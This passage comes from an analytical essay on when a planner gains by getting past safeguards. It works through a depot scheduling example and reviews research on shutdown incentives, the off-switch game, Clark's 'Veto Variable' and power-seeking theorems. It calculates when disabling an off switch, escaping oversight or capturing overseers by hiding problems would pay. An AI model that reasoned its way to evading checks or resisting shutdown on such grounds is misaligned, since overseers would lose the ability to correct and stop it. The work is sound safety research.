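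Ben-Horim and Silber (1977), in *Financial innovation*, tested the idea with linear programming, which solves problems like the depot's on a larger scale. *Financial innovations in a programming framework (London Clearing Banks 1965-85)*, a doctoral thesis by Vlachakis (1990), describes their method and extends it to Britain. Ben-Horim and Silber modelled a major New York bank and a group of four large banks, and computed shadow prices for deposits and capital from 1952 to 1970. If the theory was right, these prices should have risen before an innovation and fallen immediately afterwards.

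According to Vlachakis, the model satisfactorily explained four innovations. The first was the negotiable certificate of deposit, a tradable receipt for a deposit, in 1961. In 1965, banks began to count subordinated debentures, which are bonds repaid after other debts, as part of their capital. Commercial paper issued through related companies and loan repurchase agreements both came in 1969. The theory predicts this pattern, but prices can rise in many years without an innovation following, so a few well-timed rises over two decades are weak evidence.

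Vlachakis ran a more formal test on the London clearing banks, the large British banks that dominated ordinary lending. He solved nine versions of a bank's problem for each year from 1965 to 1985. Four used a linear objective, and five subtracted a penalty for risk, which was set to zero in one of them. For each shadow price, he sorted the 21 years by whether the price peaked and whether a related innovation appeared, then used a chi-squared test to check whether the two were independent. He also counted it as an innovation when a type of funding changed by more than 60 percent in a year.

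Vlachakis reports that, with prices smoothed over three years, rising prices significantly predicted innovation in 12 of 32 tests (37.5 percent) of the linear versions and 18 of 25 tests (72 percent) of the others. These are percentages of tests, not of innovations predicted. Without smoothing, they fall to 28.1 and 24 percent. He defends smoothing on the grounds that managers presumably respond to long-term trends rather than ordinary swings in loan demand, but acknowledges that the thesis did not test this.

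The balance-sheet constraint, which requires a bank's assets to equal its funds, gave the most consistent result. It was significant in all nine versions with smoothing and in eight without. But this constraint is an accounting identity, not a rule that a regulator imposed. Of the other 48 unsmoothed tests, only 7 were significant at the 10 percent level, when chance alone would produce about 5. With smoothing, 21 of 48 were significant, but the versions share most of their data, so these tests are far from independent.

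There are other reasons for caution. British regulators relied more on informal pressure than on fixed rules, so Vlachakis had to infer many of the limits from the ratios that banks kept. Rising interest rates can also both make a bank's funds more valuable and make customers want new products, which would produce the same association even if banks weren't responding to the cost of a constraint. In a later survey of 38 new financial instruments, Silber attributed more than half to constraints and most of the rest to changes in law and technology, but he classified them informally.

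Edward Kane, another economist, focused on what happens after firms find a way around a rule. In the passages that Vlachakis quotes, he describes a "regulatory dialectic" in which regulators and firms take turns adapting. He argues that firms usually move faster, so "avoidance lags tend to be shorter than regulatory lags". Some researchers think the Eurodollar market, which handles dollar deposits held outside the United States, grew in response to American reserve requirements and limits on deposit interest. In the 1980s, when supervisors pressed banks to hold more capital, banks expanded business that stayed off their balance sheets and required no capital backing.

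Kane's account suggests that a shadow price can go out of date quickly. Avoiding a rule lowers its shadow price, and a new rule that closes the gap raises it again, so a safeguard with a shadow price of zero for a planner today may have a positive one after the next revision. The account also allows for changes in technology and innovation by firms the rules don't cover, which makes it broader than Silber's but harder to test with a single series of shadow prices.

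Neither account predicts that every binding rule will produce a way around it. Vlachakis expects an innovation only when the shadow price passes some threshold, which makes sense if a new product takes money and time to develop. He tests for peaks in the price but does not estimate the threshold.

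## Check whether getting past it pays within the horizon

In the example so far, removing the lock at the depot takes one day and always works, so the planner breaks even at six days. Most safeguards take longer to get past, and someone may notice the attempt. Assumption 2 is that the gains still outweigh the delay and the risk before the horizon ends.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose removing the lock takes *d* days, during which the bay ships nothing. With probability *p*, an inspector catches the crew at work and the managers shut the program down for good, so the program's total shipments are zero.

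Over a horizon of *T* days, leaving the lock alone earns 10*T*. Removing it earns 12 points on each of the remaining *T* − *d* days if nobody notices, and nothing otherwise. Removal therefore pays if

(1 − *p*) × 12 × (*T* − *d*) > 10 × *T*.

Solving for *T* gives *T* > 12(1 − *p*)*d* / (12(1 − *p*) − 10) if the denominator is positive. For a removal that takes three days, the thresholds for *T* are as follows.

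| Chance of detection | Removal pays beyond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 days |
| 5% | 24.4 days |
| 10% | 40.5 days |
| 15% | 153 days |
| 16% | 378 days |
| 1/6 or more | no horizon |

At a risk of one in six, the expected score on each day after the attempt is 12 × 5/6 = 10, the same as with the lock in place, so nothing makes up for the three lost days. To break even eventually, the risk must be below one minus the ratio of the daily score with the lock to the daily score without it. A slower removal delays the break-even point but doesn't change this threshold.

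At the depot, the common claim that almost any long-horizon goal favours getting past safeguards holds only when the risk is below the threshold. A longer horizon spreads the three lost days over more output, but it does not make the risk matter less, because a planner with more days ahead also has more to lose. If the risk is 20 percent, a planner looking 10,000 days ahead has no more reason to try than one looking ten days ahead.

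The threshold exists because detection ends the program's run. If the managers refitted the lock and let the program continue, a failed attempt would lose it 30 points whatever the horizon. Removing the lock would then be worthwhile over horizons longer than 33 days at a 50 percent chance of detection, and longer than 153 days at 90 percent. Restoring a safeguard after each attempt, with no further consequence, therefore does little to deter a planner with a long horizon.

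*T* and *p* are easy to misread in the formula. *T* is how far ahead the plan is scored, which can be much shorter than the time the program stays in service. A scheduler that replans every morning for the next ten days could run for ten years and never find a three-day removal worthwhile. *p* is the risk that the planner's model predicts, so a planner that underestimates the inspectors may try something that isn't actually worthwhile.

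The formula also assumes that the planner maximises its expected score. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the depot's planner maximised the expected square root of its total score, the highest risk it could accept, however long its horizon, would fall from 16.7 to about 8.7 percent.

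### Discounting

A planner with an infinite horizon and a daily discount factor γ makes a similar comparison. Removal delays the higher income by *d* days, which multiplies its value by γ^*d*, so removal is the better plan if γ^*d* × (1 − *p*) × 12 > 10.

If removing the safeguard takes three days and carries no risk of detection, it is worthwhile only when the daily discount factor exceeds about 0.941. At 0.941, a point that arrives in 11 days counts for about half a point today. A 10 percent risk of detection raises the threshold to about 0.975, and at a risk of one in six or more, removal isn't worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. If removal took 30 days and carried no risk, the factor would have to exceed about 0.994.

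Theorems about long horizons often don't specify how long the horizon must be. For a class of decision problems, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that planners maximising their average reward, without discounting, tend to avoid shutdown. A related result, about actions that keep more options open, also holds for discount factors "sufficiently close to 1", but how close depends on the problem.

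### When a long horizon counts against removal

So far, the inspector has had only one chance to notice the work. Suppose nobody notices it, but each day afterwards there is a one in a thousand chance that someone sees the missing lock and stops the program for good. The program keeps the points it has already earned. Removing the lock on the first day now raises the program's expected total only for horizons from 19 to 362 days. Over longer horizons, the program loses more points on average from being stopped early than it gains from the extra 2 points a day.

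The planner can also wait. With 1,000 days ahead of it, its best plan is to work within the limit for about 810 days and then remove the lock, when it has less left to lose. So if the score has a fixed end date, good behaviour early on is weak evidence of how the planner will behave near the end.

A long horizon can also restrain a planner that depends on the people it deals with. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that benefits from what people produce but is too powerful for them to credibly punish. Polluting harms them and so reduces the AI's later income, and a patient enough AI keeps its pollution at a sustainable level. According to the paper, making AI systems short-sighted, which some researchers suggest to stop them resisting shutdown, could encourage powerful ones to take resources in especially harmful ways. But this restraint concerns how the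 AI treats people once they can no longer stop it. The paper also says people would be worse off than if they could still impose sanctions, so the model gives little reason to expect a patient planner to leave a safeguard alone.

### Safeguards that can stop the planner

In the previous section, random one-day closures reduced the planner's output by 5 percent at any horizon. With a chance of a permanent stop, the percentage lost depends on the horizon, because a stop also removes the output of every later day.

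Suppose the program earns 10 points a day and, at the end of each day, there is a 1 percent chance that the managers switch it off for good, whatever it does. Its expected total over *T* days is 10 × (1 − 0.99^*T*) / 0.01, which stays below 1,000 over any horizon. The total is 95.6 points over ten days, about 4 percent less than if it were never switched off, and 634 points over 100 days, about 37 percent less.

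Now suppose the planner can disable the switch in three days, during which it produces no output. Nobody stops it in that time unless they detect the attempt, and detection again means a score of zero. The table gives the highest detection risk at which disabling the switch raises the planner's expected score, next to the same figure for the lock.

| Horizon | Output lost to the switch | Highest risk, disabling the switch | Highest risk, removing the lock |
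|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4% | never pays | never pays |
| 30 days | 13% | 4% | 7% |
| 100 days | 37% | 35% | 14% |
| 1,000 days | 90% | 90% | 16% |

The lock reduces output by the same share every day, so the tolerable risk levels off at one in six. The switch removes a share that grows with the horizon, so the tolerable risk approaches certainty. The claim about long-horizon goals is therefore much stronger for safeguards that can end a planner's operation than for those that only slow it down.

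A known, constant risk of being stopped also acts as an ordinary discount factor, equal to the chance of continuing for another step, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows. The 1 percent switch gives the planner a daily factor of 0.99 even if its score doesn't discount. If the chance of a stop were above about 5.9 percent a day, the factor would fall below 0.941, and removing the lock would no longer be worthwhile at any horizon. So the switch helps protect the lock, as long as the planner can't disable the switch first.

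Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when escaping oversight is better than submitting to it for an AI that discounts future reward and faces a constant chance *s* of shutdown at each step. If the AI submits, its expected discounted reward is *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)), where *r* is the reward per step. If it escapes, it gives up one step's reward, takes a one-off penalty, and then collects *r* at every later step. With no penalty, escape is better if γ exceeds (1 − √*s*)/(1 − *s*), which is about 0.91 for a 1 percent chance of shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and the same chance, escape is better as long as the penalty is less than 48.75 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent chance, that limit falls to about 3.7 steps, and with both at 0.5, escape is worse even without a penalty.

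Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will confront people unless alignment or institutions prevent it. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that an escape attempt always succeeds. If failure meant zero reward, the AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown would try a free escape only if its chance of failing was below about 49 percent. The AI would still accept a high risk of failure, but people who design safeguards can aim to make failure more likely than that.

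The link between an agent's patience and how much it will give up also holds in more general models. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to make someone press its shutdown button or to stop them. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

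### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), an August preprint, treats people's power to stop or redirect an AI as a source of expected loss for almost any goal. The expected loss is the chance that someone uses this power multiplied by the average loss if they do. At the depot over 100 days, the 1 percent switch has about a 63 percent chance of cutting the run short, and a stop loses 581 points on average, so the expected loss is 366 points. Whatever the goal, lowering this chance raises the expected score, provided nothing else changes.

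This follows only under conditions that Clark names. The goal must take time to achieve and require the AI to keep running with that goal unchanged. Achieving the goal must not require people to exist and do well. The AI must maximise an expected value and hold its goal as "settled", meaning it doesn't expect overrides to tell it anything useful about the goal or to catch its mistakes. The comparison also holds constant people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the losses that interventions cause. Under these conditions, Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning close to true by definition.

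The AI's best response depends on prices. It can comply and bear the cost, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they intervene less, or remove their power to intervene. In Clark's formula, the gain over complying is

*qG* − *c* − *p*(*L* − *D*),

where *q* is the chance that the response works, *G* the points it recovers if it does, *c* its cost, *p* the chance that it provokes an override, *L* the expected loss from that override, and *D* the cost of living with the switch, here 366. The table applies this to the depot over 100 days, with invented probabilities and costs. Influence here means getting the managers to halve the daily chance of a stop.

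| Response | *q* | *G* | *c* | *p* | *L* | Gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Influence | 0.5 | 155 | 20 | 0.05 | 800 | 36 |
| Remove | 0.6 | 366 | 30 | 0.4 | 1,000 | −64 |

Removal recovers the most points but still comes last, because a 40 percent chance of detection is too high. The influence might consist of a good safety record or of hiding problems from the managers, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Clark calls the honest kind trust and the other capture. He observes that employees and firms face the same comparison with their overseers. They almost never remove them, but they often lobby them or make themselves too important to fail.

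People can make removal less attractive by detecting attempts, responding severely, and supplying things the AI needs. Clark points out weaknesses in each. A severe response doesn't deter an AI that is sure it will succeed. The prospect of losing what people supply deters an AI from getting rid of humanity, but it would lose little by locking out only the few people who hold the switch. An AI could also weaken these deterrents gradually before attempting removal, which a comparison of single moves can't represent. And it might move its work somewhere people can't reach, leaving them little to detect.

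Clark also tested whether AI models would reach the conclusion from its premises. In a first trial, three of eight models did not derive an incentive to reduce the chance of intervention, because the prompt had described the override as outside the AI's control. After he fixed the prompt and asked each model up to ten times, six of the eight derived the full argument in most of their answers. A single AI model scored the answers. The result concerns what follows from the premises, not the goals of any deployed system. Panels of AI models also reviewed drafts of the paper over 45 rounds, which Clark says does not count as peer review.

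The argument does not apply to an AI that is uncertain of its own goal and treats people's interventions as evidence about it, or to one that expects its overseers to catch its errors. If the depot's managers also spotted faults that would otherwise lose the program 400 points, the switch would be worth keeping. Clark also excludes AI systems that stop at a good-enough result, those whose horizon is shorter than the task, and those with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

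Even where the argument applies, it gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Clark expects a well-behaved AI that people have little reason to stop to lose almost nothing by leaving its off switch alone, so giving up much to avoid being shut down wouldn't be worthwhile. If the managers' daily chance of switching off the program were one in 100,000, the program would lose an average of about half a point over 100 days by leaving the switch alone, compared with 30 points for disabling it.

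## Ask which goals would favour getting past the safeguard

Assumption 3 is that the score deducts nothing for getting past the safeguard. How much a deduction matters depends on the rest of the goal. Suppose the depot has the same bay and solvent limit, but each tonne of solvent scores *a* points and each tonne of freight scores *b* points, both positive. The best plan gives as much of the bay as it can to whichever product scores more per tonne. The limit lowers the best score by 2(*a* − *b*) points a day if *a* exceeds *b*, and otherwise doesn't lower it. If someone draws *a* and *b* at random by a method that treats the two products alike, then for half of the resulting goals the limit doesn't lower the best score.

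That fraction depends on how much of the planner's work the safeguard covers. If the depot handled ten products and the managers limited one, the limit would hinder only a tenth of goals drawn this way, those that value the limited product most. With two products, if *a* and *b* were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that a goal could also count a product as a harm, the solvent limit would hinder three goals in eight. A limit on bay space hinders every goal that values shipping any product at all, and so does an off switch.

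### Maximising, targets and deadlines

Suppose the planner looks 60 days ahead, removing the lock takes three days, and detection ends the run with a score of zero. A planner that maximises its total earns 600 points if it leaves the lock alone and 684 if it removes the lock unnoticed. It ranks removal first as long as the risk of detection is below 12.3 percent. Under an open-ended goal like this, extra capacity is always useful, so a restriction that limits capacity keeps lowering the planner's total however well the depot is doing.

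Now suppose the score is 1 if the total reaches 550 points and 0 if it doesn't. Both plans reach 550, so removing the lock gains nothing. If the target is 650, only removal can reach it, so the planner ranks removal first unless detection is certain. An ambitious target can therefore make a planner more reckless than a goal of earning as many points as possible, because a total of 600 scores the same as a total of zero.

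The tie at 550 disappears once output is uncertain. Suppose the bay breaks down at random on one day in twenty. With the lock in place, the program can lose 5 of its 60 days and still reach 550, which gives it a 92 percent chance. With the lock gone, it can lose 11 of the remaining 57 days, and success is almost certain. A planner that maximises its chance of reaching the target therefore ranks removal first if the risk of detection is below about 8 percent. If the bay breaks down only one day in a hundred, the chance with the lock in place is already 99.997 percent, and that threshold falls to about 3 in 100,000. An easy target therefore still leaves a reason to remove the lock, but almost any drawback outweighs it.

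Some goals put speed first. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing technology would delay the milk, so the agent has no reason to do either. At the depot, a planner that wants 100 points as soon as possible needs ten days with the lock and twelve if it removes the lock first. For 550 points, it needs 55 days with the lock and 49 if it removes it first. The two routes take equally long at about 180 points, so a preference for speed favours keeping the lock only on smaller jobs.

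### Goals that give the safeguard some weight

If nobody notices, removing the lock gains the maximising planner 2*T* − 36 points over *T* days, which is 84 points over 60 days, 694 over a year and 1,964 over 1,000 days. A single deduction of 100 points for removing the lock outweighs the gain at 60 days, but not for a planner that looks more than 68 days ahead. A deduction of 2 points for each day the lock is missing works at every horizon, because it grows as fast as the gain.

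*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways a weight can be too small. The paper is about AI that takes power from humanity, but the terms also fit smaller harms. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent counts a harm as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. The 100-point deduction is a case of swamping, since it stays the same while the gain from removal keeps growing.

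Thorstad uses these terms to ask why anyone should expect developers to build agents with errors that large. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but nobody needs to worry about it. He grants that training can produce odd goals. One agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he argues that such mistakes become rarer in systems trained on text covering most of human knowledge. To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

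So the model could name a drawback that its instructions left out, which the depot's program cannot do. But a single answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how much weight the model would give that drawback when ranking plans for a long task, and the argument depends on that weight.

### Goals about how the planner acts

A deduction can apply to a result, such as the lock being missing, or to an act, such as the planner ordering its removal. Suppose the managers want to take the lock off for repairs. A planner that loses points whenever the lock is missing has a reason to cancel their repair order. A planner that loses points only for ordering the removal has no such reason, but it could still use the nearest unblocked strategy, a similar act that the deduction doesn't cover.

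Designers have to aim such a goal at the safeguard. Gallow considers agents that may care about which act they perform as well as its results. For instance, an agent that calculates digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to gather resources. He shows that for any available act, infinitely many possible goals would make that act the best one, including goals that treat removing a lock as good in itself. A goal drawn at random is as likely to favour the act as to oppose it.

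### A planner that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Going ahead is worth some amount *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows *U*, but the robot doesn't.

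Suppose the program at the depot aims at whatever the managers value and is considering removing the lock. Removal gains the managers 84 points over 60 days if the fumes are harmless, and loses them 100 if the fumes are harmful. The program puts the chance that they are harmless at 60 percent. Removing the lock without asking is then worth 0.6 × 84 − 0.4 × 100 = 10.4 points, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the program asks, the managers, who know about the fumes, approve only when removal is good for them, so asking is worth 0.6 × 84 = 50.4 points. Asking is worth 40 points more than removing the lock without asking because the managers' refusal prevents that expected loss.

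Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a rational person. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the action is good and the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives both cases some chance. The proof works because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If the switch went off at random, waiting would give the robot a mixture of *U* and zero, which is never better than the larger of the two.

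A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the person, so it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses by waiting if there is any chance that the person will make a mistake. The robot therefore has less reason to wait when it is more confident, and more reason when the person is more reliable. The table applies this to the depot, assuming that the managers refuse good removals and approve bad ones at the same rate.

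| Program's confidence that removal is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of asking, if the managers never err | Highest error rate at which asking is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.4 | 50.4 | 44% |
| 90% | 65.6 | 75.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 82.2 | 83.2 | 1.2% |

For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

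Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the belief, E[π′] is how much the person's chance of approving rises, on average, as *U* rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, while a higher chance of being overruled counts against it. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

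Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with too much uncertainty can't tell useful actions from useless ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

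### Criticism of the off-switch game

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two objections to the result. The first is that the user's answers may be misleading. In an example he adapts from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original paper, an AI assistant is 90 percent sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 to the user on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer isn't misleading. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The threshold is low because the user would lose little from a bad booking, so asking prevents little harm.

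The game was meant to save designers from having to write down the right goal. Neth objects that once answers can mislead, the outcome depends on the robot's starting beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably just as hard to get right. This seems the more damaging point for safety, because the planner stops deferring when it is confident, whether or not it has good reason to be. If the depot's program were 60 percent confident, it would ask even quite unreliable managers. At 99 percent, a small chance that the managers were wrong would be enough to make it stop asking, even if its confidence came from a faulty model of fumes.

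Neth's second criticism is that some agents would not want to learn. The game relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes an agent's expected result worse. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably refuse information, because information can mislead. An agent that doubts its own updating may refuse it too, and most real agents should have such doubts because exact updating is so hard to compute. Neth accepts that AI agents might still defer most of the time, but says this is not enough for anyone who wants a proof of safety.

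The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs. An AI assistant doesn't know this, but it does know which system the deletion code suits. The two can't share what they know. If the assistant always waits for permission, their average payoff is at most 1. They average 1.75 if it runs the older type of code without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and waits for permission only with the newer type, which can crash the older system. So the best policy sometimes acts without the person's permission, even though the person is perfectly rational.

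If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, at least one best policy is to always wait. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing a little communication, leads the assistant to defer less. They also cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original conclusion holds only if asking has no penalty. At the depot, suppose the managers take a day to answer and the program ships as usual in the meantime. Removal then starts a day late and scores 2 points less. At 99 percent confidence, asking would gain only one point without the delay, so the program goes ahead without asking.

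A further reworking, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), treats the person's preferences as messages to the robot and allows for limited rationality and for options that the person cannot compare. Again, a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what the person wants and expects the person to be irrational.

### Helping a goal and pursuing it

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly writes that becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but trying would take more time than he thinks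 it is worth and might fail.

The depot example gives some idea of how large the gap is. If *a* and *b* are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a missing lock would help achieve half of the goals. Removing the lock takes three days, so over 60 days removal is worthwhile only if *b* is less than 0.9*a*, which holds for 45 percent of the goals. With a 10 percent risk of detection, *b* must be less than 0.71*a*, and the share falls to about 36 percent. The share would fall further if some of the goals gave weight to the lock itself, which none of these do.

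If a planner ranks plans by score, only the score and the limits on its method and search can stop it from pursuing a step that would help it reach its goal. Thorstad's reasons for leaving banks alone would affect the ranking only if they appeared in the score or the search rules. His objection therefore doesn't undermine the argument for a planner whose score people can read. It is stronger against predictions about trained systems, because training may have given them some of those reasons, and nobody has a full list of their goals.

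Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue some of these means far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that neither informal arguments nor the power-seeking theorems establish this. The claim is much stronger than the one about the lock, since a planner's top-ranked plan can include removing a lock even if the planner has no use for controlling anyone.

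In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the alarming conclusions. This objection matters less for a planner with a numerical score, because promoting the goal can simply mean raising the expected score.

### Goals drawn at random

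Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. He represents this ignorance by giving every possible course of the world a random value. Each value is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

With more options or several stages, three biases appear. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value averages over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain outcome is more often either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have 38, 33 and 29 percent chances of being chosen. The bias is limited, since every act in a one-off choice among three has at least a 25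 percent chance of being chosen, and among *n* acts the minimum is 1/2^(*n*−1).

The agent also tends to keep its present desires. In Gallow's example, it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would commit it to one of them. Keeping its desires leaves two possible futures and changing them leaves one, so if the values of all three futures come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

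Finally, the agent favours choices that allow more choices later, and this bias can be strong. Suppose it is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If it cares only about getting the best prize, it will wait four times in five, because the first prize is the best only one time in five. But Gallow warns that wanting further choices differs from wanting to survive. He describes a game in which an agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette for the chance to choose again, and an agent with random desires will often play.

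In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth". One objection is that the independence assumption treats the values of two futures as unrelated even if the futures differ by a single shipment, whereas real goals usually give similar outcomes similar value. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow agrees that this assumption is the one to challenge, but asks critics which distribution they would use instead.

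In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. His agents care only about final outcomes, and the distribution of goals need only treat outcomes alike, rule no goal out, and exclude agents that are indifferent to everything. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another offers and more. If that position extends the range in every direction, practically every agent prefers it and would run at least a small risk to get it, because the agent can improve on any plan in the smaller range by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

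If removing the lock took no time or resources, it would add plans that yield more solvent and rule out none. This would help with half of the positive goals and make no difference to the other half. If agents with goals in the second half decided by coin toss, three quarters of the positive goals would lead to removal. But removal adds no freight, so for the second half it would not be worth even the smallest amount of time or resources. According to Tarsney, staying in operation usually extends the range of outcomes an agent can reach in every direction, provided that the agent can still choose to do nothing. Almost every goal therefore gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off.

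A larger range of options is not always more attractive, though. Suppose the managers offer to replace the 2-tonne limit on solvent with a 3-tonne limit on freight. The new limit allows more plans, but only the half of goals that value solvent more would favour the change. Tarsney proves more generally that if the larger range covers different outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely.

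Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly over what goals can be about. In Gallow's model, an agent may like or dislike its own acts, including removing a lock, and a random goal is as likely to oppose the removal as to favour it. In Tarsney's model, only outcomes count, so removing a lock can never leave the agent worse off if doing so uses no resources. Tarsney's model fits the depot's program better because the program scores only tonnes shipped. Which model fits a trained AI system depends on what its training has led it to value.

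Tarsney also shows that his result predicts little. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. He expects the result to predict more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. The lock at the depot is an ordinary case. If removing it takes three days, a program that starts the removal can ship at most 228 tonnes in 60 days, while one that leaves the lock alone can ship 240. Neither range of options includes the other, so power alone doesn't determine which the planner will choose. The choice depends on what each tonne is worth.

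## See how far the power-seeking theorems apply

When nobody knows a planner's goal, we can't tell from its score whether getting past a safeguard would help it. Researchers have tried instead to prove that certain choices are best under most goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists four papers with theorems of this kind. The central one, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, is about shutdown and keeping options open. It doesn't cover locks or spending caps, so applying it to safeguards in general takes an extra argument.

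### An average over many goals

The paper starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve many different goals, and turns this into a number called POWER. To find the POWER of a state, take a collection of reward functions. For each one, work out the highest total reward an agent could collect from that state onwards, then average the results. The authors subtract the reward for the state itself, because the agent has no influence over where it already is. They also rescale the result, because totals grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The definition is

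POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the best total from state *s* and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there.

Suppose a planner can turn left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between B, C and D. It then collects the chosen outcome's reward at every step forever. Let each outcome's reward be an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The left branch has a POWER of 1/2, because its only outcome, A, has an average reward of 1/2. The right branch has a POWER of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers. Neither figure depends on the discount factor.

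A different collection of reward functions would give different figures. For example, if every function rewards A with 1 and everything else with 0, the left branch has a POWER of 1 and the right branch has a POWER of 0. So the theorems compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself instead of relying on one collection.

### Swapping values between outcomes

Turning left is best under a goal that values A at 10, B at 5, C at 2 and D at 0. Swapping A's value with that of B, C or D produces a goal under which turning right is best. Every goal under which turning left is best has three such partners, and no two of these goals share a partner. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to A, B, C and D, 6 make left best and 18 make right best.

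Those 24 versions are the goal's orbit. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, one option beats another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, it is strictly ahead at least as often as it is strictly behind, so equal counts are enough. The three-to-one ratio comes from a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which proves that if the larger branch contains *n* separate copies of the smaller one, the larger branch is at least as good for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in every orbit.

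The count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, but people who build AI systems don't pick goals from an orbit at random. The original paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that goals which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

Moving to the state with more POWER isn't always the best choice either. In one small environment in the paper, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Going north-east is still best for two thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the northern route is a detour for them. POWER averages how well the agent could do across goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it, but counting the goals for which a route is best ignores the size of each gain.

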